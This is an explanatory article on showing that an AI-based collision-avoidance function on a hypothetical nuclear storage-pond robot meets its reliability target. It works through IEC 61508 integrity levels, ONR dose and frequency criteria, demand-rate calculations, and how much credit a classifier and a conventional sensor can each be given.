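# Showing that an AI-based collision-avoidance function meets its reliability target

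## The safety function, the pond robot example and the measures of reliability

A robot avoids collisions by detecting obstacles and stopping or steering before it hits them. Where a collision could injure people or release something harmful, the equipment that prevents it is a safety function, and the operator has to show in advance that it will rarely fail when it is needed. Engineers have established methods of showing this for switches, relays and conventional software. It is harder to show for a robot that recognises obstacles with a neural network trained on examples and then chooses an avoiding action with a separate program of written rules. Engineers can only estimate the network's error rate by testing it, whereas the rule program can be checked by mathematical proof, and a reliability figure for the whole function has to account for both.

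### A hypothetical robot in a storage pond

Anderson (2022), in *Safety Case Framework for Autonomous Robotics for Nuclear*, gave figures for this combination using a hypothetical robot. Chris Anderson was a research associate at the University of Manchester, working in RAIN, a publicly funded programme on robotics and AI for the nuclear industry. Anderson called the example a strawman, meaning a first draft for others to criticise. Anderson and Dennis (2023) then described it in a short paper, *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, and thanked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, and the site operator Sellafield Ltd for their comments. These comments did not amount to approval, as there was no real robot to approve.

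The imagined robot floats on a pond more than ten metres deep, where a reactor's spent fuel sits under water. Anderson modelled it very loosely on Lilypad, a real autonomous surface vehicle. Its task is to map the pond without an operator's help, so that the people who later clear it know where to work. The safety case is a set of linked web pages on the Autonomy and Verification site, with a page for each claim or argument. The main page, *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*, contains the reasons for using a robot. Sediment makes a camera hanging from a crane ineffective, while the robot can add lidar (laser ranging), sonar and image classification. Workers would also spend less time beside the pond.

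The robot brings hazards of its own. Its propellers could splash contaminated water up to a metre beyond the edge, it could break down and become radioactive waste, or it could ignite hydrogen at the surface. The example concentrates on collision. *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments* (Anderson, 2022), a set of slides, describes an accident in which the robot hits the side, damages the pond lining, and lets out liquor (the contaminated pond water) from the top five centimetres. A containing wall around the pond catches the leak, so the public receives no dose. A worker nearby receives less than 2 millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose scaled to its effect on health. For comparison, the slides put a 100 g bag of Brazil nuts at 0.01 mSv.

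That dose is an assumption based on general experience of such sites, and a real operator would substitute its own figure. Anderson also pointed out that calculating the robot's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², might show that it could never hit hard enough to damage the pond, in which case it would need no safety function against collision. The example assumes that the hazard analysis found that the robot could hit hard enough to cause damage.

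### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), which concerns self-driving vehicles, likewise ties it to "a given system operating in a given environment". The place can completely change what safety requires. Anderson describes Vega, a remotely driven robot that surveyed contamination in a ventilation channel at the Dounreay nuclear site. Vega needed a lanyard so that people could pull it out, but it needed no collision protection.

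UK nuclear practice divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard, a firm that makes software for drafting safety cases, describes a claim as an assertion put forward for others to accept, usually that a system has some property. Evidence can be an established fact, an assumption, or a smaller claim with support of its own. The argument is the reason the evidence is enough to support the claim.

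Anderson's top claim is that the robot is adequately safe to map the pond. A narrower claim, several levels down on Autonomy and Verification's page about the collision hazard, is that the design keeps this hazard under control. Three arguments support the narrower claim, one for each of two alternative protections and one about a planned recovery operation in case the protection fails. The evidence, such as test records and failure analyses, would come below these arguments. Any link in this structure can have a gap. For example, a thousand correct detections in clear water are good evidence about clear water, but someone still has to argue that they carry over to a pond full of sediment.

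A safety case that looks complete can also miss the hazard. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018) cites as a warning the RAF Nimrod that crashed over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 servicemen. Its designers had put fuel pipes close to possible ignition sources, and the people who later wrote its safety cases did not spot the danger.

### Demands, failures and integrity levels

A safety instrumented function (SIF) is the chain of equipment that acts to prevent one particular hazard. According to the glossary of the instrument maker PR electronics, it typically consists of a sensor subsystem, a logic solver and a final element. On the pond robot, the sensor subsystem has to detect the wall, the logic solver has to decide what to do about it, and the propeller motors, which are the final element, have to respond. The function fails if any of these parts fails, so it can't be more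 reliable than its least reliable part.

Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates two kinds of requirement on a safety function: what it must do (here, stop or turn before a harmful impact) and how likely it must be to do it. A *demand* is an occasion on which the function must act to prevent an accident. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the function fails to act correctly on a randomly chosen demand. With a pfd of 10⁻³, it fails on average once in a thousand demands.

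The words "randomly chosen" become especially important when the chain includes a neural network. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines pfd as the "safety-related non-availability" of a system when a demand arrives. That definition suits a relay, which is out of action from the moment its contacts weld until somebody finds the fault. Its pfd is the share of time it spends in that state. An image classifier, however, can work exactly as built and still mislabel certain views, so its pfd depends on how often those views occur in the pond. This is determined by the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in use. The same classifier can therefore have a much higher pfd in a murky pond than in a clear one.

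The other measure, *dangerous failure frequency*, is how often per hour or per year a part fails in a way that disables the safety function. It excludes failures that only stop the robot, such as a relay that opens by itself and ends the afternoon's surveying. A relay stuck closed counts as a dangerous failure because it leaves the propellers turning when the robot reaches the wall.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses pfd for functions with at most one demand a year, and dangerous failure frequency for functions that face more frequent demands or work continuously. It sets four bands for each measure, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. The last column below converts the hourly frequencies into years.

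| Level | Low demand: average pfd | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures at that frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

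The two sets of bands line up at one demand a year because a year has 8,760 hours, or nearly 10⁴. At that demand rate, a function with a pfd of 10⁻³ lets through 10⁻³ accidents a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is close to the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in either column. The bands no longer match when demands are more frequent. At 100 demands a year, the same pfd lets through an accident every ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too poor even for SIL 1. Estimating the accident rate from a pfd therefore requires the demand rate. Anderson quotes figures in both units, sometimes for neighbouring parts of the same chain, so readers have to check the unit of each figure.

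Each SIL has matching development requirements as well as a number. Software does not wear out; its faults are present from the first day and cause failures only when particular inputs expose them, so a designer cannot read a failure rate off a component data sheet. Many claims about safety software are therefore process-based claims, in which people justify a reliability figure by how they developed and checked the program rather than by a count of its failures.

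These bands are from the second edition of the standard, published in 2010. For the third edition, Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the first part, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### What UK law and the regulator add

Reaching a target figure does not by itself satisfy UK law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which people in the industry usually call reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that an operator may decline a further safety measure only when the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In familiar situations, following relevant good practice is normally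 enough to meet this test, but for a novel machine it is only a starting point.

ONR expects the justification for safety software to have two legs, which are set out in its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). *Production Excellence* is a demonstration that the developers did sound work at every stage, from specification to testing of the finished system. *Independent Confidence Building Measures* are checks on the finished product by people independent of the supplier, preferably with different methods. ONR gives the example of a crane grab that must not dig too deep into a waste silo. An auditable development record supports the first leg, while analysis of the source code and independent tests support the second. ONR (2026) has since proposed the name "programmable safety systems" for this class of equipment, in a revision of its principles due by the end of the year.

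### Method 1: whiskers that cut the power

Anderson offers two protections against collision. Method 1 is a guard, a simple device separate from the robot's control system. Whiskers like a cat's surround the robot. When one touches something, it presses a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. Autonomy and Verification's page on the guard's design specifies no programmable parts. The guard shares only a power supply with the control system, and it also cuts power to the propellers if that supply fails.

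Because the robot floats, it coasts after the power is cut. The designer must therefore also show that the energy of its worst remaining impact, plus a margin, is below the energy that could do damage. This calculation uses ordinary mechanics, and the rest of the device is simple enough for an engineer to analyse switch by switch.

In normal operation, the robot's intelligent control system still avoids obstacles, and the whiskers act only when it fails. The safety case needs little from the control system except that it not fail too often. Anderson and Dennis note that a guard that has to act too often wears out or tempts the operator to disable it. They also call Method 1 relatively crude. It can stop the robot but cannot make it back away or steer round the obstacle, which is a large part of what an autonomous robot is for.

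### Method 2: avoidance as the safety function

In Method 2 the intelligent avoidance is itself the protection. It consists of an image classifier, a second obstacle sensor, a vote between the two, a rule-based decision component, a conventional motor controller and the propeller motors. ONR expects designers to follow the normal rule of keeping control and protection separate, so that the failure of one cannot affect the other, but concedes that this may be difficult in a robot and that the design "may have to get creative". Method 1 largely keeps this separation, but Method 2 loses a good part of it because the component that decides how to avoid the wall is part of the program that runs the robot.

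Suppose the robot is heading for the pond wall. Its camera takes an image, and the classifier labels what the image shows. If the label means an obstacle is in the robot's path, the classifier sends a signal. A collision sensor, which might use ultrasound or lidar, independently detects the wall and also sends a signal. The sensor's hardware and software are traditional, developed under a standard such as IEC 61508. Autonomy and Verification's *Other O1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.3 Assumptions* gives the "inability to justify the safety of the Image Classifier" as the reason for the second sensor.

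A one-out-of-two vote combines the two signals, so either one alone can trigger avoidance. If sediment hides the wall from the camera but not from the collision sensor, the robot still reacts. The vote also causes more false alarms, because a mistaken detection by either device triggers a manoeuvre.

The result goes to the decision component, which repeatedly takes in the current inputs, applies its rules to pick an action, and acts. If there is an obstacle ahead, the action might be to turn. The conventional controller then uses ordinary control equations to convert that decision into commands for the two motors, which keep one propeller running and reverse the other. This turns the robot away from the wall.

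The decision program could also freeze, or choose an action outside the robot's safe limits. Runtime monitors compare its decisions with those limits, and a watchdog timer catches a program that has stopped responding. In either event, the robot falls back to the same safe state as in Method 1, with the power off. Autonomy and Verification is less consistent about timing. In its part-by-part account of Method 2, the collision sensor "along with a timer" can override anything the classifier reports. In its main argument, a timer that cuts the power after a slow manoeuvre is only an extra that designers may need if the dose could exceed 2 mSv.

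All of this depends on at least one sensor detecting the wall. If both miss it, the vote produces no signal and the decision component has nothing to act on. The runtime monitors cannot correct this, because they take their input from the same sensors.

### Why the two kinds of AI need different evidence

Proving that a program is correct requires a written definition of "correct", which is feasible for the decision component. Its rules have stated conditions and actions, which together define a set of possible states. A verification tool can search those states for any in which the program has received an obstacle signal but continues as before. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds for every case in the model, including cases that no tester would have thought to try.

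A comparable specification for the classifier would have to define, for every image the camera could produce, whether it shows an obstacle. Nobody can write such a definition, which is why developers train a network on examples. Engineers must instead measure reliability by showing the classifier images with known answers, counting the obstacles it misses and inferring a rate. That rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. Inspecting the network's internals does not make up for the missing specification either. Research for ONR describes machine learning as opaque, with methods for validating it still under development.

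Classical safety standards fit the rule program much better than the network. The slides *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), which discuss warehouse robots, list IEC 61508 among the standards that assume behaviour "fully specified at design time" and faults that an engineer can enumerate. The slides find that neither assumption holds for large-scale robotics with machine learning.

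One response is to arrange the parts so that less depends on the network. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper by Matt Luckcuck and five co-authors on which Anderson and Dennis built, recommends never connecting a learned classifier directly to the motors. A "governor" that is easier to analyse should check its output first. Method 2 follows this advice in part. The classifier reaches the motors only through a decision component that engineers can verify, and a conventional sensor can raise the alarm without the classifier. But a proof about the decision component covers only what it does with its inputs, so engineers need separate evidence that "no obstacle" was true when the sensors reported it.

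### How finished the example is

In 2023, Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain that Method 1 can be used now". They thought Method 2 would be feasible in the medium term if suitable verification tools appeared. The software they had in mind for building and checking the rule program was academic and ran on Java, whereas a safety engineer would want an operating system and programming language made for safety-critical work. They attributed the delay mainly to missing languages and tools, not to the lack of a method. They also presented the two protections as alternatives. A real case would probably need only one, and its author could delete the other.

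Many of the evidence nodes are placeholders because nobody has built the robot. In Autonomy and Verification's design argument for Method 2, the margin on impact energy is "n%", the running-in period before first use is "n cycles", and the interval between routine tests could still be set in operating hours, deployments or years. Where the text states that separate people designed and verified the equipment, it includes a bracketed note for the future author to explain what that independence is. The reliability figures Anderson attaches to the parts also have no test results behind them yet, and a developer would have to justify them.

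## Setting the target from demand rate and consequence

Before justifying those figures, a developer has to know how good they need to be. The calculation is a single division:

required pfd = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

If the function faces two demands a year and the operator can tolerate one accident in a thousand years, the required probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.001 ÷ 2, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Most of the work is in determining the demand rate and the tolerable accident frequency. The tolerable frequency depends on how much harm the accident would do, so the analyst has to establish the hazard and the dose first.

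### The hazard and the dose

Anderson and Dennis regard the preliminary hazard analysis as probably the most important task in the robot's development, partly because it can show that a safety function is unnecessary. They want it to cover every task and every phase of the robot's life at the particular site, not just the robot's behaviour.

For each hazard, the analyst estimates the unmitigated dose, the dose a person would receive if the safety function did nothing. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) calls for one estimate for a person on the site and one for a person outside it, and the more demanding result applies. For the pond robot, the on-site dose is less than 2 mSv and the off-site dose is zero.

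Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, inspectors disregard faults that could give no more than 0.5 mSv on the site or 0.1 mSv outside it. Larger doses can call for a design basis analysis, which formally demonstrates, on cautious assumptions, that the plant's protection copes with the fault. For faults more frequent than one in a thousand years, ONR expects this analysis only if the unmitigated dose could exceed 20 mSv on the site or 1 mSv outside it. The pond collision, at up to 2 mSv, is below that threshold, so its operator could omit the design basis analysis but would still have to show in another way that the risk is ALARP.

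### How often an accident may happen

ONR gives two frequencies for each band of dose. It considers the risk unacceptable above the higher one, the *basic safety level*, and its inspectors stop looking for improvements below the lower one, the *regulatory focus level*. The table gives the draft's figures for any single accident affecting a person on the site, and the last two columns show those figures divided by two demands a year.

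| Dose to a person on site | Basic safety level, accidents a year | Regulatory focus level, accidents a year | pfd to meet the basic safety level | pfd to meet the regulatory focus level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 20 mSv | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 to 200 mSv | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 200 to 2,000 mSv | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Over 2,000 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

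A separate set of figures for people outside the site starts at 0.1 mSv and covers all accidents at a facility combined. These figures are not needed for the pond robot, because the public receives no dose.

The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The final version will replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020). ONR does not list the frequencies in the table as revised. The lower level, previously called the "basic safety objective", has a new name, and ONR stresses that operators should not treat it as a target. ONR also intends to update the risk framework once a government expert panel reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk.

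None of these figures is a legal limit. ONR compares the existing ones to reference levels, derived from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy on risk. Operators may set their own criteria, and the ALARP duty still applies below the basic safety level. In the 2 to 20 mSv band, the division therefore gives a range from 5 × 10⁻² down to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the operator has to argue where in that range further improvement stops being reasonable.

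The pond robot's dose is below the range in the first row. In *A combination of analyses has shown that the SIF's SSC meets its reliability targets*, a page of the pond robot case, Anderson argues that four unprotected failures a year would be acceptable at this dose. If so, the division sets no requirement, and ALARP is the only argument for a reliable safety function. But the dose is an assumption, so a cautious developer might use the 2 to 20 mSv row anyway, as the calculations below do.

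### Equipment classes and the limit on software

Besides the division, ONR uses a classification guide that sorts safety functions into three categories according to the unmitigated dose and the frequency of demands. A Category A function plays a principal role in nuclear safety, a Category B function makes a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. The main equipment for Category A, B and C functions is Class 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A backup can usually be one class lower.

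ONR expects a range of reliability from each class, and its guide on computer-based systems adds narrower limits for software. The figures below apply either to pfd or to dangerous failures per year, depending on how the equipment works.

| Class | Expected range for equipment | Usual starting claim for a computer-based system | Best claim for a computer-based system | Development techniques ONR initially expects |
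| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | SIL 4 |
| Class 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Class 3 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

With current techniques, an operator can justify a pfd no lower than 10⁻⁴ for any single computer-based safety system. ONR may accept a lower figure if software engineering improves. An operator who offers no special justification should claim no better than about 3 × 10⁻¹, a failure on nearly one demand in three. If the division requires a pfd below 10⁻⁴, one computer-based system is not enough. Where failure could cause a large release of radioactive material, ONR currently expects the second system to be simple hardware.

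A worker dose below 2 mSv suggests Category C, and therefore Class 3. Yet Anderson claims 10⁻⁴ each for the collision sensor and the decision component. According to ONR's guide, a SIL 4 system should always deliver a claim of that size. A real developer would have to decide whether such a small hazard justifies SIL 4 development or whether to claim less.

### Where two demands a year could come from

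Anderson puts the robot's unmitigated failure rate at less than 2 a year for collision and less than 2 a year for splashing, 4 in all, and attributes it mainly to the image classifier. The figures are in "pdfy", which the page does not define. It probably stands for probability of dangerous failure per year, but a probability cannot be 2, so the figures must be frequencies.

The page contains no derivation, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the robot approaches an obstacle 200 times a year and the classifier misses it 1% of the time. On 198 approaches, the robot sees the obstacle and turns away as part of its normal operation. The other two are demands, because something else has to prevent the collision.

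Counted this way, a demand is an approach on which the classifier has already failed. The pfd must then describe only the rest of the function, under the conditions in which the classifier failed. An assessor could instead count all 200 approaches as demands and include the classifier in the pfd. Both methods give the same accident frequency. Combining two demands a year with a pfd that includes the classifier would count the classifier's 99% success rate twice and make the robot look 100 times safer than it is.

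ONR allows an operator to group faults that the same safety measures protect against and add their frequencies, and it warns against splitting similar faults to escape a requirement. The avoidance function protects against both collision and splashing, so it faces 4 demands a year if these arise separately. If one missed wall causes both a collision and a splash, adding the frequencies counts that miss twice, which is conservative. Using 4 demands a year instead of 2 halves the required pfd.

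The miss rate has a much larger effect. The next table keeps the 200 approaches and considers one hazard.

| Obstacles missed | Demands a year | pfd for one accident in 10 years | pfd for one accident in 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1% | 2 | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 10 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 20 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30% | 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
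| 100% (no credit for the classifier) | 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a miss rate of 5%, the stricter target reaches ONR's limit for a single computer-based system, so that system could not compensate for a classifier with a higher miss rate.

The example is weak here because Anderson and Dennis make no reliability claim for the classifier, yet the rate of two demands a year, as derived above, depends on the classifier catching 99 obstacles in 100. That is a reliability claim, even though it enters the calculation as a demand rate. Without it, the assessor has to use the last row.

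ONR's guidance on software leaves unclear how much credit the classifier deserves. For control systems, ONR sets the threshold for special justification at 0.3 failures a year. A claim of two failures a year is weaker, so it would need no special justification. But the same claim expressed per approach is a 1% miss rate, which is 30 times better than the general limit of 3 × 10⁻¹. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine small credits from several low-integrity computer systems to reduce the assumed demand rate. It wants the total credit in any one sequence of faults to be no better than about 10⁻¹. Applied to the 200 approaches, that limit would give 20 demands a year. A developer who wanted to assume 2 demands a year would need good evidence about the classifier, even if the safety function never relied on the classifier.

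### More than one demand a year

Under IEC 61508, a function with at most one demand a year is in low-demand mode, and its target is a pfd. A function with more frequent demands is in high-demand mode, and its target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A function that keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. The pond robot's function has two demands a year for each hazard, which puts it in high-demand mode, although Anderson gives the collision sensor's figure as a pfd.

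The rule exists because a broken part stays broken until somebody finds it. Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months, so the pfd is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. With one demand every ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.005, or one in 2,000 years. With four demands a year, the same calculation gives 0.02 accidents a year, twice the relay's failure rate, which is impossible if someone repairs the relay after each accident. At that demand rate, a demand usually occurs before the next test can find the fault, so the accident frequency approaches the relay's own failure frequency.

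In high-demand mode, the designer therefore takes the hardware's limit from the tolerable accident frequency without dividing by the demand rate. One accident in 1,000 years is at the strict end of SIL 2. A designer who mistakenly used the low-demand column would look up 5 × 10⁻⁴ and get SIL 3.

This reasoning does not apply to a sensor that misreads a scene, because a technician has no broken part to find and repair. Accidents from misread scenes rise with the number of demands, however frequent the demands are. The pond robot would need a limit on hardware failures per hour and a limit on misread scenes per demand, and the accidents from both causes combined would have to stay within the tolerable frequency.

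### Errors in the demand rate

Anderson notes that the pond robot's demand figure leaves out other activities and ageing, and that a real safety case should include both. Lowering the robot into the pond or lifting it out could bring it up against the wall. A camera window that clouds over would raise the miss rate from month to month. One extra demand a month would raise the total for a hazard from 2 a year to 14. The pfd required for one accident in 1,000 years would then fall from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 7 × 10⁻⁵, below ONR's limit for a single computer-based system.

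Parts other than the classifier can also create demands. ONR points out that failures of control and instrumentation equipment may themselves start a sequence of faults. In Method 2, a fault in the decision program could drive the robot at a wall that both sensors had detected. That one fault would create the demand and also disable the response, whereas dividing by the demand rate assumes that the cause of a demand does not affect the function's chance of responding. The robot would hit the wall unless a runtime monitor cut the power. One such uncaught fault every 100 years would by itself cause ten times as many accidents as the stricter target allows.

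A demand rate taken from test images can also be badly wrong. Suppose the classifier misses 0.5% of obstacles in clear water and 5.5% in murky water. A test set with 90% clear images would give a miss rate of 1%, or two demands a year. But if 80% of approaches in the real pond are through murky water, the miss rate is 4.5%, or nine demands a year.

The developer also needs to test whole approaches, because the miss rate per image does not show how often the classifier will miss the wall throughout an approach. The camera may take 50 images as the robot nears the wall. If the classifier missed the wall in each image independently with a probability of 1%, it would practically never miss it in all 50. But if it misses because sediment hides the wall throughout the approach, all 50 images fail together, and about 1% of approaches could become demands.

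The number of approaches matters as much as the miss rate. A robot that maps a pond by following its walls might make 200 approaches in a few days. The operator could reduce the yearly total by surveying less often, but under the draft principles a safety case should not focus on changing how often an activity happens simply to lower the annual risk. ONR also expects operators to calculate failure frequencies as if the system ran continuously when classifying normal-operation systems that run intermittently. If the two misses came from 100 hours of surveying, that would be a rate of about 175 a year.

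### A dose above 2 mSv

A leak from below the top five centimetres of the pond, or a worker standing closer than assumed, could raise the dose above 2 mSv. Anderson and Dennis think the same protective strategies could apply up to 20 mSv, although the safety case lists extra protection that might be needed above 2 mSv.

The function would initially move into Category B and its main equipment into Class 2, where ONR expects a stricter pfd of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² instead of 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. Anderson's argument that the unprotected failure rate was acceptable would also fail, because four accidents a year is 40 times the basic safety level for doses of 2 to 20 mSv.

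ONR allows some judgement near the boundary between categories. In one of its worked examples, an air filter's housing could fail and give a laboratory worker a dose of 3 mSv, which initially gives Category B. An operator might argue for Category C, because the accident would affect one trained and monitored worker in a dust mask and the dose estimate is cautious. In a second version, the filter is outdoors and its failure would give 2 mSv to each of 100 people in a nearby canteen, so ONR sees a good argument for keeping Category B.

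The pond robot's operator would therefore need to know how many people work near the pond and who they are, as well as the dose. ONR also tells assessors to assume the more demanding category when a function is close to a boundary and the estimate is uncertain, so an estimate of 1.9 mSv based on general experience of such sites would probably not keep the function in Category C.

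## Deciding what each sensor is relied on to do

Method 2 detects obstacles in two ways, and the developer must decide how much of the required reliability each has to supply. Anderson assigns all of it to the collision sensor, with a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴, and none to the image classifier. In *The architecture and algorithms have been designed such that the hazard is mitigated*, a page of the pond robot case, Anderson calls the classifier an "unclaimed support". The classifier still runs and may detect most walls, but Anderson calculates reliability as if it missed them all.

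The developer could instead claim a modest figure for the classifier. Anderson and Dennis do not think this is feasible yet for learned components, and in their example it would gain little. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer claimed that the classifier fails on three demands in ten. If its misses were independent of the sensor's, the chance of both missing would be 3 × 10⁻⁵. The decision component has a claimed figure of 10⁻⁴, so if both figures are treated as pfds, the total for detection and decision would fall only from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

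A reliability claim for the classifier would be more useful if the developer could justify a pfd no better than 10⁻² for the collision sensor. A classifier with a pfd of 10⁻¹ might then bring the pfd for detection down to 10⁻³. To support that figure, the developer would have to know how the classifier performs on the approaches where the sensor fails, and a thousand test approaches would include only about ten of those.

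In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) recommend looking first for a design that needs little trust in the AI. In one of their examples, a car uses AI image analysis for adaptive cruise control, while a separate function that uses lidar or radar and simple rules prevents collisions. Mistakes by the AI make the ride worse or trigger the safety function more often, but the safety argument does not depend on the AI being right.

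### The vote, case by case

The one-out-of-two vote starts an avoiding manoeuvre if either device reports an obstacle.

| Classifier | Collision sensor | What the robot does | How the safety case counts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects the wall | Detects the wall | Avoids it | Success |
| Misses the wall | Detects the wall | Avoids it | Success |
| Detects the wall | Misses the wall | Avoids it | Failure, since the classifier has no credit |
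| Misses the wall | Misses the wall | Carries on | Failure |
| False alarm from either device | No obstacle present | Makes an unnecessary manoeuvre | Not counted, since there was no demand |

Claiming nothing is cautious when only the classifier detects the wall, because the robot avoids the collision and the calculation still records a failure. But the classifier could also do harm, which adds a second term to the calculation:

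probability that detection fails = P(both miss) + P(the sensor detects the wall but the classifier prevents the response)

The first term cannot exceed the sensor's own pfd, however closely the two devices' misses are related. The sensor's figure of 10⁻⁴ therefore holds for the pair only if the second term is zero. If the classifier prevented the response on one demand in a thousand, it would add 10⁻³, ten times the sensor's allowance.

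A programmer could introduce this fault while trying to reduce unnecessary turns. A rule that ignores a sonar echo whenever the classifier labels the scene as drifting sediment would reduce them, but it would also let the classifier override the sonar.

Delay is easier to overlook. Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second, its sensor detects a wall at 2 metres, and the robot needs 1.5 metres to turn. The decision component then has one second to react. If it waits for the classifier's next result, and a complicated image takes 1.2 seconds to process, the robot hits the wall even though the sensor detected it in time.

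*Reasoning about the Reliability* describes a precedent for the vote in the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The reactor shuts down if either a software-based system or a hard-wired one requests it. Both requests lead to the same safe state, whereas the pond robot has to choose a manoeuvre.

### How much the classifier's vote is worth on a demand

The two demands a year derived above are the approaches on which the classifier has already failed. It therefore cannot make up for any of the sensor's misses on them, even if it catches 99% of obstacles overall.

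The vote can help only on demands with some other cause. Suppose that lowering and lifting the robot add 12 demands a year, and that the classifier performs as well on these as it does on average. It would miss all 2 of the original demands and 0.12 of the new ones, or about 15% of the 14, which is 15 times its average miss rate of 1%. The actual rate could be higher, because the camera may well not work normally while the robot hangs from a crane.

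The demand rate already includes the benefit of the classifier getting more chances as the wall comes closer, because an approach counts as a miss only if no image triggers avoidance in time.

The classifier also affects how well the collision sensor appears to perform. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a similar arrangement in a simulated car, where a neural network drove and a separate safety monitor with lidar could apply the brakes. They saved the network at successive stages of training and let each version drive the same scenarios until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each crash with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds, and measured the proportion of crashes it prevented.

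Further training of the network could make the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor could not handle. A round of training could even make the network's own driving safer but the car as a whole less safe. The simulated car was primitive and its training was at an early stage, so the study does not show how common this is. It does show that the monitor's success rate, measured once, cannot be assumed to hold for every later version of the network.

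The pond robot's collision sensor must therefore meet its 10⁻⁴ target on the approaches the classifier does not handle. A retrained classifier might handle every plain concrete wall and leave mainly thin or oddly angled objects, which the sensor may also have difficulty detecting.

### False alarms and steering

If the robot responds to an alarm by cutting the power, a false alarm mostly wastes survey time, since floating with the propellers off is its safe state. Method 2 steers the robot instead, so a false alarm in open water can turn it towards a wall that it was safely passing, or make it reverse a propeller near the edge, where splashing is also a hazard.

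Even a low false alarm rate could matter. Suppose the camera takes one image a second and the classifier reports a non-existent obstacle in one image out of a thousand. The robot would make about 360 unnecessary turns in 100 hours of surveying. If one such turn in 10,000 ended in a harmful collision, there would be 0.036 accidents a year, or 36 times the stricter target of one in a thousand years. The collision sensor may detect a wall in the robot's new path in time, but the original demand rate did not include this extra demand on the sensor.

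Other safety equipment has the same problem. ONR's guidance gives the example of relief valves, where each extra valve makes it more likely that one will open when it should not. Terrosi and colleagues point out that unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, although their simulation left such collisions out.

The classifier's errors can also affect which way the robot turns. The vote indicates only that something is ahead, so the decision component needs other information to choose between left and right. If that information comes from the classifier, the sonar might correctly detect one wall and the robot might then turn into another that the classifier had labelled as open water. This is a realistic concern because Autonomy and Verification limits the rule program to a small number of simpler decisions and describes the classifier as "making complex decisions".

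A developer who wants to claim no reliability for the classifier could restrict it in two ways. An alarm from the classifier alone could stop the robot but not steer it, and only the collision sensor could determine the direction of a turn. That sensor would then have to cover the robot's sides as well as its front, and the robot would stop more often.

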